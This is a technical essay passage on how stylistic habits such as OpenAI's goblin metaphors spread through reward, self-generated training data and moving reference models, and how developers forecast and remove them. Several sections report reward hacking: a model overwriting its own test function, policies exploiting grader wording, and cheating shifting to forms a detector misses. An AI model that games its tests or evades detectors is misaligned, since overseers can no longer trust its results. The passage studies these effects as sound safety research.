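The behaviour could still have been present despite the zero in the last row, since a violation that occurs in 8% of attempts has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 36. These counts show that the behaviour became more common, but they don't show that the reward caused the increase, because there were no comparison runs in which the behaviour went unrewarded.

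## Feedback from a model's own outputs, and the goblin habit

Most of the growth measured so far happened within a single training run. But a new model often learns from text that an earlier model wrote, so a habit can keep growing from one model to the next even if each run adds only a little.

A model's outputs can feed back into training through three loops. In the *sampling loop*, as a habit appears in more rollouts during a run, reward has more chances to reinforce it. In the *data loop*, developers use a model's outputs as SFT examples or preference pairs for the next model. In the *reference loop*, each run uses the previous run's final model as its reference, the model from which the penalty measures distance.

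The plain-gradient law already includes the sampling loop, which ends when the training run does. The data loop and the reference loop determine whether the next run starts from the habit's old frequency or its new one.

### What copying loses

Reusing outputs does not make a habit more common on average. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses a cycle in which a simple model learns from a body of text, writes new text to replace a fraction α of it, and hands the result to the next model. If the new text consists of M words drawn independently, a word with frequency μ keeps that frequency on average, and the variance of the change is

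α²μ(1−μ)/M

When α is 1, this is the Wright–Fisher model. The randomness is tiny at the scale of real training data, except for the rarest habits. If a company replaced an entire dataset with a million independent responses, the frequency of a habit that appears in 1% of responses would typically change by 0.01 percentage points.

Rare words are much more likely to disappear. A word that occurs once in 100,000 words has a 37% chance of not appearing in the next 100,000. Riis ran the cycle for 12 generations on the works of three authors, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it.

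| Author | Words surviving, 25% of text replaced each time | Words surviving, all text replaced | Three-word sequences surviving, 25% replaced | Three-word sequences surviving, all replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Conan Doyle | 86% | 47% | 72% | 21% |
| Jane Austen | 85% | 45% | 66% | 17% |
| Charles Darwin | 83% | 41% | 66% | 17% |

Sequences disappear faster than words because all three words in a sequence must survive and reappear in the same order. When the model no longer has an example of what follows a pair of words, it falls back on the last word alone, and the prose becomes more generic. In another run, Riis added odd spellings to Austen's text. The cycle removed many of them, but it also removed rare correct words.

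In these simulations, a word that disappears can never return, which is not true of a neural network, and Riis does not claim that large language models follow the same equations. The result about averages holds more generally. Copying alone does not, on average, make a rare word more common from one model to the next, so a habit that keeps growing needs something that raises its share of the text after one model writes it and before the next learns from it.

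### What filtering adds

Developers rarely reuse everything a model writes. Suppose they keep the highest-scoring quarter of responses, and responses containing a certain phrase score a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average. The log-odds of a response containing the phrase are then about 0.13 higher among the kept responses than among all responses, and a model that imitates the kept responses exactly will use the phrase at that higher rate.

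Sampling settings can also change the proportions, even when no grader is involved. *Temperature* controls how strongly a model favours its likelier words. Lowering it to 0.7 divides the log-odds between two candidate words by 0.7. If a model opens 60% of its answers with one word and 40% with another, and each new model learns from the last one's outputs at this temperature, the more common opening reaches 64% after one round and 92% after five. Riis describes the extreme case, in which the model always writes its likeliest word, so an opening with a slight majority appears in every answer after one round.

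Researchers have deliberately built such datasets around goblins. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which studies how fine-tuned habits carry over from one context to another, gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 prompts and an instruction to be nerdy and always mention a goblin, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and kept only the responses that obeyed. Asked for the time in Perth, the model quoted the ancient wisdom of the goblins. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), another team added a similar habit to preference data, with three to six goblin metaphors per response, to test whether reshaping the reward could keep a model from learning it through DPO.

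Filtering can also preserve structure that copying would lose. Riis compares two rules for what enters the shared text when the models that write it look several words ahead. Under a *descriptive* rule, the models publish whatever they generate. The text then becomes *shallow*, meaning a model with a short memory could have written it, so looking ahead no longer helps. Under a *normative* rule, which rewards a quality that short-memory models can't produce, some of the longer structure survives indefinitely.

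In a simulation with a vocabulary of five words, Riis measured this extra structure as the divergence between the text and what a short-memory model would write. It fell practically to zero under the descriptive rule and levelled off above zero under the normative one. (The paper gives the final level as 2.57 bits in one place and as 0.109 in another, so its size is uncertain.)

However, a filter preserves only what it checks for. Riis filtered text based on Doyle's fiction, keeping only what the model could continue for another five words. The surviving text was easier to continue but more repetitive. A filter that checks for quality but also favors one kind of metaphor would preserve the quality and make the metaphor more common.

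### A reference model that moves

With a reference penalty of weight β, a habit's log-odds can rise by at most (R₁ − R₀)/β above their value in the reference model. If the reward gap R₁ − R₀ is 0.05 and β is 0.1, the log-odds can rise by at most 0.5. A habit that appears in 0.1% of the reference model's responses can then reach only 0.16%, however many times developers repeat the training with the same reference. If they replace the reference with the latest model after every run, each run can add another 0.5 to the log-odds.

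| Runs completed | Same reference throughout | New reference after each run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.16% | 13% |
| 14 | 0.16% | 52% |
| 20 | 0.16% | 96% |

In 14 runs, the log-odds rise by 7, from −6.9 to 0.1. The penalty is equally strong in every run, but it no longer limits the total rise across runs.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor would give little warning that the habit is growing. For this habit, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between consecutive models never exceeds about 0.03 nats, but the divergence between the fourteenth model and the original is 2.9 nats, nearly a hundred times as large.

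Updating the reference model between runs also makes a habit harder to remove. If the developers discover the preference after the fourteenth run and remove it from the reward, the optimum for the next run is 52%, the habit's frequency in the new reference. The penalty, which earlier limited the habit, now discourages the model from dropping it. If the reference were still the original model, the same correction would return the optimum to 0.1%.

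A company can pass a model's habits on to the next reference model without deliberately copying the old one. If the new reference comes out of SFT on examples from the last model, it starts with that model's habits, even if the company trained everything else from scratch.

These figures assume that every run is long enough to reach its limit and that the reward gap never changes. Shorter runs would need more rounds. The iterative DPO experiment by Zhang and colleagues is only a partial test, because each round used newly written answers as well as a new reference.

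### The goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

The goblin habit developed over several models, as OpenAI described in a post of 29 April 2026. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began looking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. Because both words are rare, these increases are about 1.0 and 0.4 in log-odds. The words were still uncommon enough that OpenAI was not especially alarmed. It now thinks the habit may have started before that launch.

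The next rise came with GPT-5.4 (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 5 March 2026). This time OpenAI found that the words were concentrated in responses that used Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses did (66.7/2.5 = 26.7, compared with 33.3/97.5 = 0.34).

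A playful instruction could produce some playful metaphors without special training, but mentions of goblins and gremlins seemed to increase from one release to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the rewards it used to teach personalities. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

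OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training the words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. The company also searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI's explanation combines the sampling loop and the data loop. Reward for a playful style made the words more common in rollouts, some of those rollouts became SFT examples, and SFT then made the next model more likely to write the words. OpenAI does not discuss reference models, so there is no evidence on whether the reference loop contributed.

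### How much the reward favoured goblins

The 76.2%, like the win rates for bold text, shows the direction of the reward's preference but not its size. OpenAI describes the rewards for creature metaphors as "particularly high" but publishes no average difference in score.

The percentage allows a rough check on whether the preference was real. It takes at least 21 datasets to get 76.2%, with goblins ahead in 16 of the 21. If the reward had no preference and the datasets were independent, goblins would be ahead in 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to arise by chance. But the datasets may well overlap, and OpenAI chose this reward after looking at several, which makes a chance result somewhat more likely.

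The percentage also gives a relative measure of the preference's size. If the differences in average score follow a bell curve across datasets, the typical difference is about 0.7 times their standard deviation. Converting this to the standardised reward gap requires knowing how that standard deviation compares with the spread of scores within a group of rollouts, which OpenAI has not published. Without the gap and the step size, nobody outside the company can calculate a selection coefficient for goblins from the audit.

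Dividing the rise in log-odds by the number of updates would give an average coefficient, but the number of updates is unknown too. Part of the rise may also have come from SFT, in which case attributing all of it to reinforcement learning would overstate the reward's effect.

The audit also does not establish that the reward favoured the words themselves. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways than one that doesn't, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Goblin mentions could therefore have increased only because they tended to appear in playful answers. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word in otherwise identical answers and scoring both versions. The raccoons, ogres and pigeons suggest that selection acted on something broader than one word, perhaps on any metaphor that describes a technical problem as a small creature.

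### How far the habit spread

If mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, as claimed, transfer would be almost complete. Goblins could still have been more common in one condition than the other, since similar proportional increases can start from different rates.

Figures for the released models fit this claim less well. PC Gamer, reporting on the post a day later, gave the change in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for several personalities. GPT-5.2 was the natural comparison because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. The last column compares each rise in log-odds with the rise under the Nerdy personality, assuming the word is rare throughout.

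| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Rise in log-odds | Share of the Nerdy rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 3.7 | 100% |
| Quirky | +737% | 2.1 | 58% |
| Friendly | +265% | 1.3 | 35% |
| Default | +64% | 0.5 | 13% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell | below 0 | – |

A second report, *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?*, gives the same figure for Nerdy but a 3.2% fall for the default personality. The text of OpenAI's post gives no change for any single personality, so it can't be used to check either figure. PC Gamer's figure looks more reliable because it belongs to a fuller list, in which only Efficient and Professional declined. The −3.2% may be the figure for one of those two. The second report also attributes to OpenAI a finding about pretraining data that does not appear in the post.

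Either way, mentions grew far more under Nerdy than under the default. They became about 40 times as frequent under Nerdy, so the ratio of Nerdy to default mentions rose 24-fold if default mentions rose by 64%, and 41-fold if they fell by 3.2%.

The two comparisons may both be correct, because they measure different things. OpenAI's samples tracked the effect of training as it happened. The comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 reflects every difference in how the two models were made, including whatever OpenAI did to shape the default personality. If other rewards or examples discouraged whimsy in ordinary answers, they could have reversed most of the spread before release. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask different questions from people who don't.

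In PC Gamer's list, the rise gets smaller as the personalities get less playful, which hints at partial transfer. Reinforcing goblins under one prompt may also have made them more likely under similar prompts. But OpenAI may have trained Quirky and Friendly with separate rewards that favoured playful language, which could have produced the same ranking.

GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI never offered that personality with GPT-5.5, but the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. It is unclear whether the habit spread through shared weights during reinforcement learning or through the SFT data. OpenAI found creature words in that data but doesn't report how many examples contained them, how this compares with ordinary text, or how many came from earlier models.

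Training on the model's own outputs could have been enough to spread goblins beyond the Nerdy personality. Suppose a company trains a new model on a random sample of ChatGPT's responses and leaves out the personality prompts. Nothing in the data then labels the Nerdy responses, so the new model learns the average rate of goblin mentions across all responses. Nerdy produced 66.7% of the mentions in 2.5% of responses, so that average is 2.9 times the rate in the other responses. One round of this training would nearly triple the goblins in ordinary answers without any further reward for them. If the company kept the prompts, the model could learn to confine goblins to Nerdy. OpenAI doesn't say which of these cases its SFT data resembled.

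### What the remedies changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Removing the personality's prompt could have caused this drop without any change to the model's weights. If former Nerdy users then got goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would fall by about 66%.

For future training, the company removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data with creature words. Removing the reward ends selection for the habit but leaves it at whatever frequency it has reached, so the next model could still learn it through SFT on old outputs. Filtering the data prevents this, but if the reward had stayed in place, reinforcement learning could have made the habit common again from a low starting frequency.

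A keyword filter would also delete legitimate answers about troll folklore or pigeon diets, and it would keep a metaphor about a mischievous hamster if hamsters were not on the list. If the reward actually favored whimsical metaphors in general, the model could replace the filtered creatures with others unless the reward changed as well.

GPT-5.5 can't show whether these measures work, because OpenAI began training it before finding the cause. Employees testing the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and the company resorted to adding an instruction to the Codex prompt. The instruction, quoted in full in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids the model to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came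 Back to Haunt Us*, it appeared twice in the prompt.

PC Gamer called this a "band aid solution", which is fair for GPT-5.5, because an instruction makes the habit less frequent under one prompt but doesn't change the weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, for users who want the goblins back.

Small outside tests provide mixed evidence of how well the instruction worked. In *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a LessWrong post, five GPT models each gave ten one-word answers beginning with "g". Without a system prompt, 11 of the 50 answers were "goblin", and with the Codex prompt none were. But the rest of the Codex prompt also affected the answers, since GPT-5.5 never said "goblin" without the prompt, and its most common answer still changed from "garden" to "gumption" with it.

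GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" most often, eight times out of ten, which does not match OpenAI's history of the habit. When the models discussed fantasy and adventure, goblins came up in one of ten replies from GPT-5, one of ten from GPT-5.1 and none from the later models. These tests asked for a word or a topic, whereas OpenAI's figures came mostly from metaphors in everyday use. A model can have a strong habit of calling a software bug a goblin without being especially likely to choose goblins as a topic.

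ChatGPT continued to mention goblins in everyday use. On 5 May, six days after OpenAI's post, TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) described a long conversation about a presentation in which ChatGPT blamed conversion problems on a "file-format goblin" and also mentioned a "spreadsheet goblin". One user's conversation can't show how common the habit was.

To test the fix, OpenAI would have to count creature metaphors in a model trained entirely after it removed the reward and filtered the data, using the same prompts as for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If the count were low, OpenAI still would not know which change was responsible. To find out, it would need at least two more training runs from the same starting model, one with only the reward removed and one with only the data filtered.

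## Predicting and reversing the spread of a habit

OpenAI found the cause of its models' goblin habit only after the habit had spread. Reflection, the company behind Beam, tried to forecast such changes before training began. The forecast in the *Beam Model Technical Report* requires three numbers: how often the SFT model shows a habit, how strongly the planned reward favours it, and how fast the training recipe changes a policy.

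### How the forecast works

Reflection took a few dozen groups of responses from the SFT model and scored them with the reward it planned to use. These scored responses give a habit's frequency, p, and its standardised reward gap, g. The third number is a learning constant, written κη, which belongs to the training recipe rather than to any one habit. Reflection fitted it on one completed run and reused it for the others. The forecast for a habit's log-odds, L, is then

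dL/dt ≈ 2κηg·p(1−p)

which is the plain-gradient law in its doubled version. A habit grows if g is positive, shrinks if g is negative, and stays at its SFT frequency if g is close to zero.

Reflection does not give κη, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a habit with a g of 0.5 rose from 20% to 40% of responses over 98 updates in a completed run. Fitting the equation to this rise gives a κη of 0.05. The table uses this value to forecast three other habits that also start at 20%.

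| Updates | Favoured (g = +0.3) | Neutral (g = 0) | Penalised (g = −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 30% | 20% | 14% |
| 200 | 47% | 20% | 11% |
| 300 | 65% | 20% | 8.4% |
| 500 | 84% | 20% | 5.9% |

The penalised habit declines more and more slowly, and getting it down to 1% would take about 3,400 updates.

Developers can also score the same responses with a different reward and compare the two forecasts before training. For instance, a penalty of 0.6 standard deviations would change the favoured habit's g from +0.3 to about −0.3, so the forecast for update 500 would drop from 84% to about 6%.

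A few dozen groups are enough to estimate g for common habits but not for rare ones. With 40 groups of 16 responses, the standard error of g is about 0.1 for a habit at 20% and about 0.4 for a habit at 1%. An even rarer habit may not appear in the sample. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, gave a small open model, Qwen3 4B, programming problems with a loophole that let a response replace the function that tested it. Before training, the model used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of responses. After 200 updates, it cheated this way about 79% of the time. A sample of 640 responses from the original model would have had a 56% chance of containing no examples of this cheating.

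### What Reflection tested

The main accuracy figure in the Beam report is about gains in reward, not about habits. Reflection used a second equation for these,

dR/dt = κησ_R

where R is the average reward and σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Reward rises quickly when responses to the same prompt get very different scores, and stops rising when they all get the same score.

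Across 318 post-training runs, the gains this equation predicted for each component of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. Reflection compared this with the pass@k ceiling, roughly the reward the model would get if it always gave the best of k attempts. The ceiling alone had a correlation of 0.46. Based on the squared correlations, the equation accounts for about 62% of the variation in actual gains and the ceiling for about 21%.

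A correlation doesn't show that the predicted gains were the right size, because doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. The runs may also amount to fewer than 318 independent tests, since a company developing one model tends to reuse its prompts and starting checkpoints.

Reflection reports that its equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using the same κη and only measurements from before training. These predictions are useful to a developer, but the predicted direction depends only on the sign of g, so a correct direction does not test the rest of the equation. Reflection plots forecasts of misbehaviours against their observed frequencies but gives no success rate or average error.

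Reflection presents both equations as consequences of the same update, but they predict different rates of growth. If the reward is always 1 or 0, earning it counts as a habit, so both equations apply. The reward equation then predicts growth twice as fast as the habit equation when half of the responses earn the reward, and 50 times as fast when one in a hundred does. The reward equation actually follows from the exponentiated-gradient rule, under which rare behaviours do not start slowly. The correlation of 0.79 is therefore not evidence for the factor p(1−p) in the habit equation.

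The forecasts also cover only part of Beam's training. Reflection trained one model for conversation and safety and another for reasoning and agentic tasks, then trained Beam to imitate both. The 318 runs were used to develop the conversation model, and a habit's frequency could change again during the imitation step.

### Tool use after three kinds of SFT

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked how habits that the open Tülu 3 models had learned in SFT changed during DPO and reinforcement learning. Some habits became more common and others less, though they generally did not disappear, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which habits would grow and which would shrink. They suggest checking which features the DPO data favoured, and this would be close to measuring g.

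Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) report enough detail in *PRIOR* to try the forecast on someone else's experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open model that can read images, to use one tool that enlarges part of an image and another that runs Python code. They prepared three SFT datasets of 2,000 examples each, with about the same total length. In each dataset, a quarter of the examples used no tools. The rest made one tool call in one dataset, two or three in another, and at least four in the third.

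All three models then went through the same 32 GRPO updates, each with 512 questions and five responses per question. Only a correct final answer earned a reward.

| Calls per tool-using SFT example | Tool use after SFT | Tool use after RL | Accuracy after SFT, with tools | Accuracy after SFT, tools removed | Accuracy after RL, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 75.0% | 59.3% | 59.7% | 67.7% |
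| 2–3 | 58.5% | 20.8% | 47.4% | 62.1% | 67.7% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% | 5.4% | 43.5% | 63.5% | 66.2% |

The models ended up about equally accurate but used tools at very different rates. Their tool use after SFT was a poor predictor of this, since all three used tools in at least half of their responses. Their accuracy with and without tools was a much better predictor. Access to tools made almost no difference to the accuracy of the one-call model, but it lowered the accuracy of the other two by about 15 and 20 percentage points.

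These differences give a rough estimate of g. If each model's tool-free answers were as accurate as its answers with the tools removed, then the tool-using answers were less accurate by about 0.5 points for the one-call model, 25 points for the model with two or three calls, and 40 points for the model with four or more. The corresponding values of g are about −0.01, −0.5 and −0.8. These estimates would predict that tool use stays near 68% in the one-call model and falls in the other two, furthest in the last. This prediction would have missed only the one-call model's rise to 75%. The accuracies come from evaluation questions, so scoring responses to the training questions might have revealed a small advantage for tools.

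The forecast is less accurate about speed. With κη fitted to the model with two or three calls, it predicts final tool use of 11% for the last model, but the actual figure was 5.4%. Assuming constant selection, without the factor p(1−p), gives 6.6%.

Neither rule accurately predicts the result of a longer run, in which Hu and colleagues trained the model with four or more calls for 64 updates. Tool use fell from 59.8% to 12.3% in the first eight updates and to 0.12% by the end. Fitted to the first eight updates, the plain-gradient law with a constant g predicts a final rate of 1.1%, while constant selection predicts about one in 100 million. The decline slowed as tool use became rare, but less than the plain-gradient law predicts.

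In another run, tool use fell and then rose, which no constant g can produce. Hu and colleagues cut the dataset with four or more calls per tool-using example from 2,000 examples to 320. They kept the tool-using examples with the most reasoning before each call, along with some that used no tools, and repeated them all to keep the amount of SFT about the same. After this SFT, tool use fell from 58.5% to 2.9% in 16 RL updates and then climbed unevenly to 19.1% by update 64.

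The model may have got better at using its tools, which would have changed the sign of g. Alternatively, tools may have helped on a minority of questions, where their use grew slowly while it collapsed on the rest. Only the second explanation fits Hu and colleagues' replicator equation, in which accuracy can improve both with and without tools, but whichever option is more accurate on a given question remains so. In either case, a developer would have had to measure g again during the run to predict the recovery.

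### Removing a preference leaves the habit

The same equation describes what happens when developers discover a habit and change the reward. In the invented example, the favoured habit appeared in 84% of responses after 500 updates. The table shows what that percentage would be after another 500 updates, depending on what the developers do.

| Change at update 500 | New g | Frequency at update 1,000 |
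|---|---|---|
| None | +0.3 | 95% |
| Halve the preference | +0.15 | 92% |
| Remove the preference | 0 | 84% |
| Reverse the preference | −0.3 | 20% |
| Remove the preference and restart from the SFT model | 0 | 20% |

Removing the preference makes g zero, so the habit stops growing but does not decline. To reverse the habit, developers need a negative g or a different starting model.

However, if a reference penalty still measures distance from an older model in which the habit was rare, the penalty will pull the habit back down. It is also possible for g to remain positive after the reward model has lost its own preference, because the habit still accompanies better answers, so developers should measure g again after correcting a reward model rather than assume g is zero.

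### Penalties for habits as they appear

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried to make g negative soon after a habit appeared. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for 200 updates on mental health counselling and, separately, on writing short stories. Every five updates, another language model read 32 recent rollouts and could propose a penalty for one habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A judge then checked every rollout and subtracted 0.5 from its reward for each penalised habit it contained.

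When the reward model was the only training signal, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%, and nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. When Baldo and colleagues used penalties, "Okay" at first spread in the same way and stopped spreading only when a penalty explicitly covered it.

| Measure, late in training | Reward model alone | With penalties |
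|---|---|---|
| Listed habits per counselling reply | more than 4 | fewer than 2 |
| Score on a counselling benchmark | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Score on a creative-writing benchmark | 56.0 | 60.8 |

The reward model gave lower scores to the models trained with penalties, so a developer who watched only the reward would have chosen the models trained without them, which were worse.

Common habits persisted at low rates under a penalty. This fits the growth law, since a penalty has less effect as fewer rollouts contain the habit. Rarer habits disappeared within a few updates, which does not fit the law, but they may only have become too rare to see. A habit with a frequency of 0.2% would be missing from all 512 rollouts in about a third of updates. The procedure drops a penalty once no rollout triggers it, so nothing would then counteract the reward model's preference until the habit was common enough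 for the language model to detect again.

### Penalties compared with filters

A filter leaves unwanted rollouts out of the update instead of lowering their reward, as a penalty would. In the growth law, a perfect filter makes g zero and a penalty makes it negative.

Wong and colleagues compared the two methods on the programming loophole. With a detector that was always right, cheating ended at about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under the filter. The filter removed every rollout that cheated successfully, but it kept correct answers that also tried to replace the test function. These attempts became more common, and cheating rose slowly along with them. The hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues describe would explain the rise in attempts if correct answers included them more often than wrong answers did. The increase could then spread to full cheating through shared weights.

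With less accurate detectors, penalties still prevented cheating more reliably than filters. Cheating rose above 20% in four runs with filters and one with penalties. But filters interfered slightly less with what the model was supposed to learn, and programming performance was 2.3% higher with them at the same detector accuracy. Filtering out a good answer by mistake only wastes it, whereas penalizing it teaches the model to avoid similar answers.

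The kind of mistakes a detector makes can matter more than the number. When Wong and colleagues based penalties on a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time, one run learned to cheat, bringing the average cheating rate to 15%. Penalties based on a probe, which uses the model's internal activity to detect cheating, kept the rate at 0%, although the probe was right only 80% of the time. A language-model judge was right only about half the time during training, but it flagged 85–95% of the cheating. It worked fairly well as a penalty but failed as a filter in two of three runs.

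The effect of a filter also depends on whether it removes responses before or after the algorithm calculates advantages. Suppose two responses in a group of eight cheat and score 1, and the other six fail and score 0. If the filter removes the two cheats first, the remaining scores are equal, so every advantage is zero and the update has no effect. If it removes them afterwards, the six failures keep their advantages of −0.58. The update makes those failures less likely, which makes all other responses more likely, including the cheats.

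### Correcting the grader

A better reward model would remove the cause of the habits instead of counteracting them. Baldo and colleagues used the habits they had found in counselling to build about 15,000 new comparisons. In each, the preferred reply showed none of the habits and the rejected one showed at least one. They then trained a new reward model on these comparisons and the roughly 30,000 original examples.

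When they trained a policy with the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. This time the policy exploited mostly different habits. The new reward model was 78.61% accurate on test comparisons and the old one was 78.48% accurate, so this usual measure did not reveal the change in which habits were favoured.

Reflection repeatedly corrected its graders while developing Beam. To teach the model when to decline a factual question, it first tried a five-level reward. Confident correct answers scored higher than hedged correct ones, and hedged wrong answers scored higher than confident wrong ones. The grader judged confidence from the wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. Reflection then switched to three levels and instructed the grader to count hedged answers as declining.

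Reflection made similar corrections to the conversation model's training. Under the first recipe, the model's score in Reflection's own evaluations peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. Under the second, the score levelled off early. Reflection fixed the exploits it had found, and under the final recipe the score rose throughout training. Some of these corrections also involved better SFT models, so changes to the graders may not explain all of the improvement.

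### Markdown, templates and unwanted questions

Reflection also used its forecasts to design filters and reward changes meant to reduce Beam's unnecessary Markdown formatting and heavily templated answers. It does not report how common these habits were before and after, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Unnecessary follow-up questions had a different origin. Reflection had included tasks in which the model used tools on behalf of a simulated user, who did not always provide all the necessary information at the start. Asking questions was useful in these tasks and sometimes required. After training on this data, the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. The data included both SFT examples and reinforcement-learning tasks, so either could have spread the habit.

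Reflection added two graders to the conversation reward instead of removing a preference from it. Removal might have done nothing here, because the habit probably came from tasks where it helped. One grader penalised unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions. The other penalised withholding content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering. Reflection weighted each penalty according to how often human raters agreed with the grader, and multiplied the preference score by the results.

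When a penalty multiplies the score, its size depends on how good the answer otherwise is. If the penalty halves the score, a reply worth 0.9 loses 0.45 points, while a reply worth 0.2 loses only 0.1. A follow-up question therefore lowers the score most when the answer is otherwise good, and only slightly on prompts where every answer is poor.

Reflection says that the penalties reduced the unwanted questions, but again gives no figures. It also doesn't say whether the model still asked necessary questions in tool-use tasks. If the habit could spread from those tasks to conversation, the effect of the penalties could spread from conversation to those tasks and reduce the necessary questions too.

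### Disguised variants and useful correlates

A penalty acts only on what the grader can detect. When training rewards both a detectable and an undetectable form of cheating, penalising the detectable form leaves the undetectable form fully rewarded. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that policies penalised for detectable cheating ended up with a high rate of undetectable cheating.

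Wong and colleagues saw possible signs of the same problem. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In the other runs, accuracy fell only slightly or rose. They had too few runs to be sure the models were learning to evade the detector. A developer can check for substitutes by counting a broader category than the penalized one, such as all stock openings instead of just "Okay".

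Penalties can also reduce useful traits that tend to accompany the penalised one. Soubki and colleagues found that a trait declines when it is negatively correlated with what earns the reward, and a penalty can create such a correlation. Suppose half of a model's answers use bullet points, and 80% of those answers include a safety warning, compared with 40% of the others. A penalty that lowers the score of bulleted answers by half a standard deviation puts answers with the warning, on average, about 0.2 standard deviations below those without it. If nothing else in the reward favours the warning, it will become less common too. The length penalty that made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sound more confident may have worked this way.

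The extreme case is a penalty with no other reward to balance it. *RLVP* (2026), which studies how to penalise rule-breaking during a task, found that training on the penalty alone reduced task success to zero in every run, because a model can avoid the penalty by doing nothing useful. It recommends keeping task success as the main reward and adding both a reward for following the rule and a penalty for breaking it.

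### Starting again with different data

Restarting from the SFT model avoids the long decline only if the habit is rare in that model. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reported that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and SFT together rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers do not claim that this holds for other models. In models where it does, correcting the reward would barely change those properties, so developers would have to change the pretraining or SFT data.

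The obvious way to reverse a habit is to remove training examples that show it, as OpenAI did with goblins. Google DeepMind's post *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly. It considers seven possible reasons and examines three traits: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. One reason a filter could fail is that examples that don't visibly show the habit may still teach the model something that makes it more likely.

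Another option is to rewrite examples, as Reflection did when it made the reasoning in its SFT conversations more concise and less templated. The resulting model scored no higher before reinforcement learning but improved much faster under the same recipe. Reflection's reward equation would explain the faster improvement only if the rewritten data had increased the spread of scores within groups, and the company does not report whether it did.

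SFT data can also change whether a habit improves accuracy. After 32 updates, access to tools lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points for the model trained on the full dataset with four or more calls per tool-using example, but raised it by 1.2 points for the model trained on the 320 selected examples. Hu and colleagues used the same reward for both models, which were about equally accurate without tools. According to a language-model judge, the second model more often chose suitable inputs for its tools and made better use of the results.
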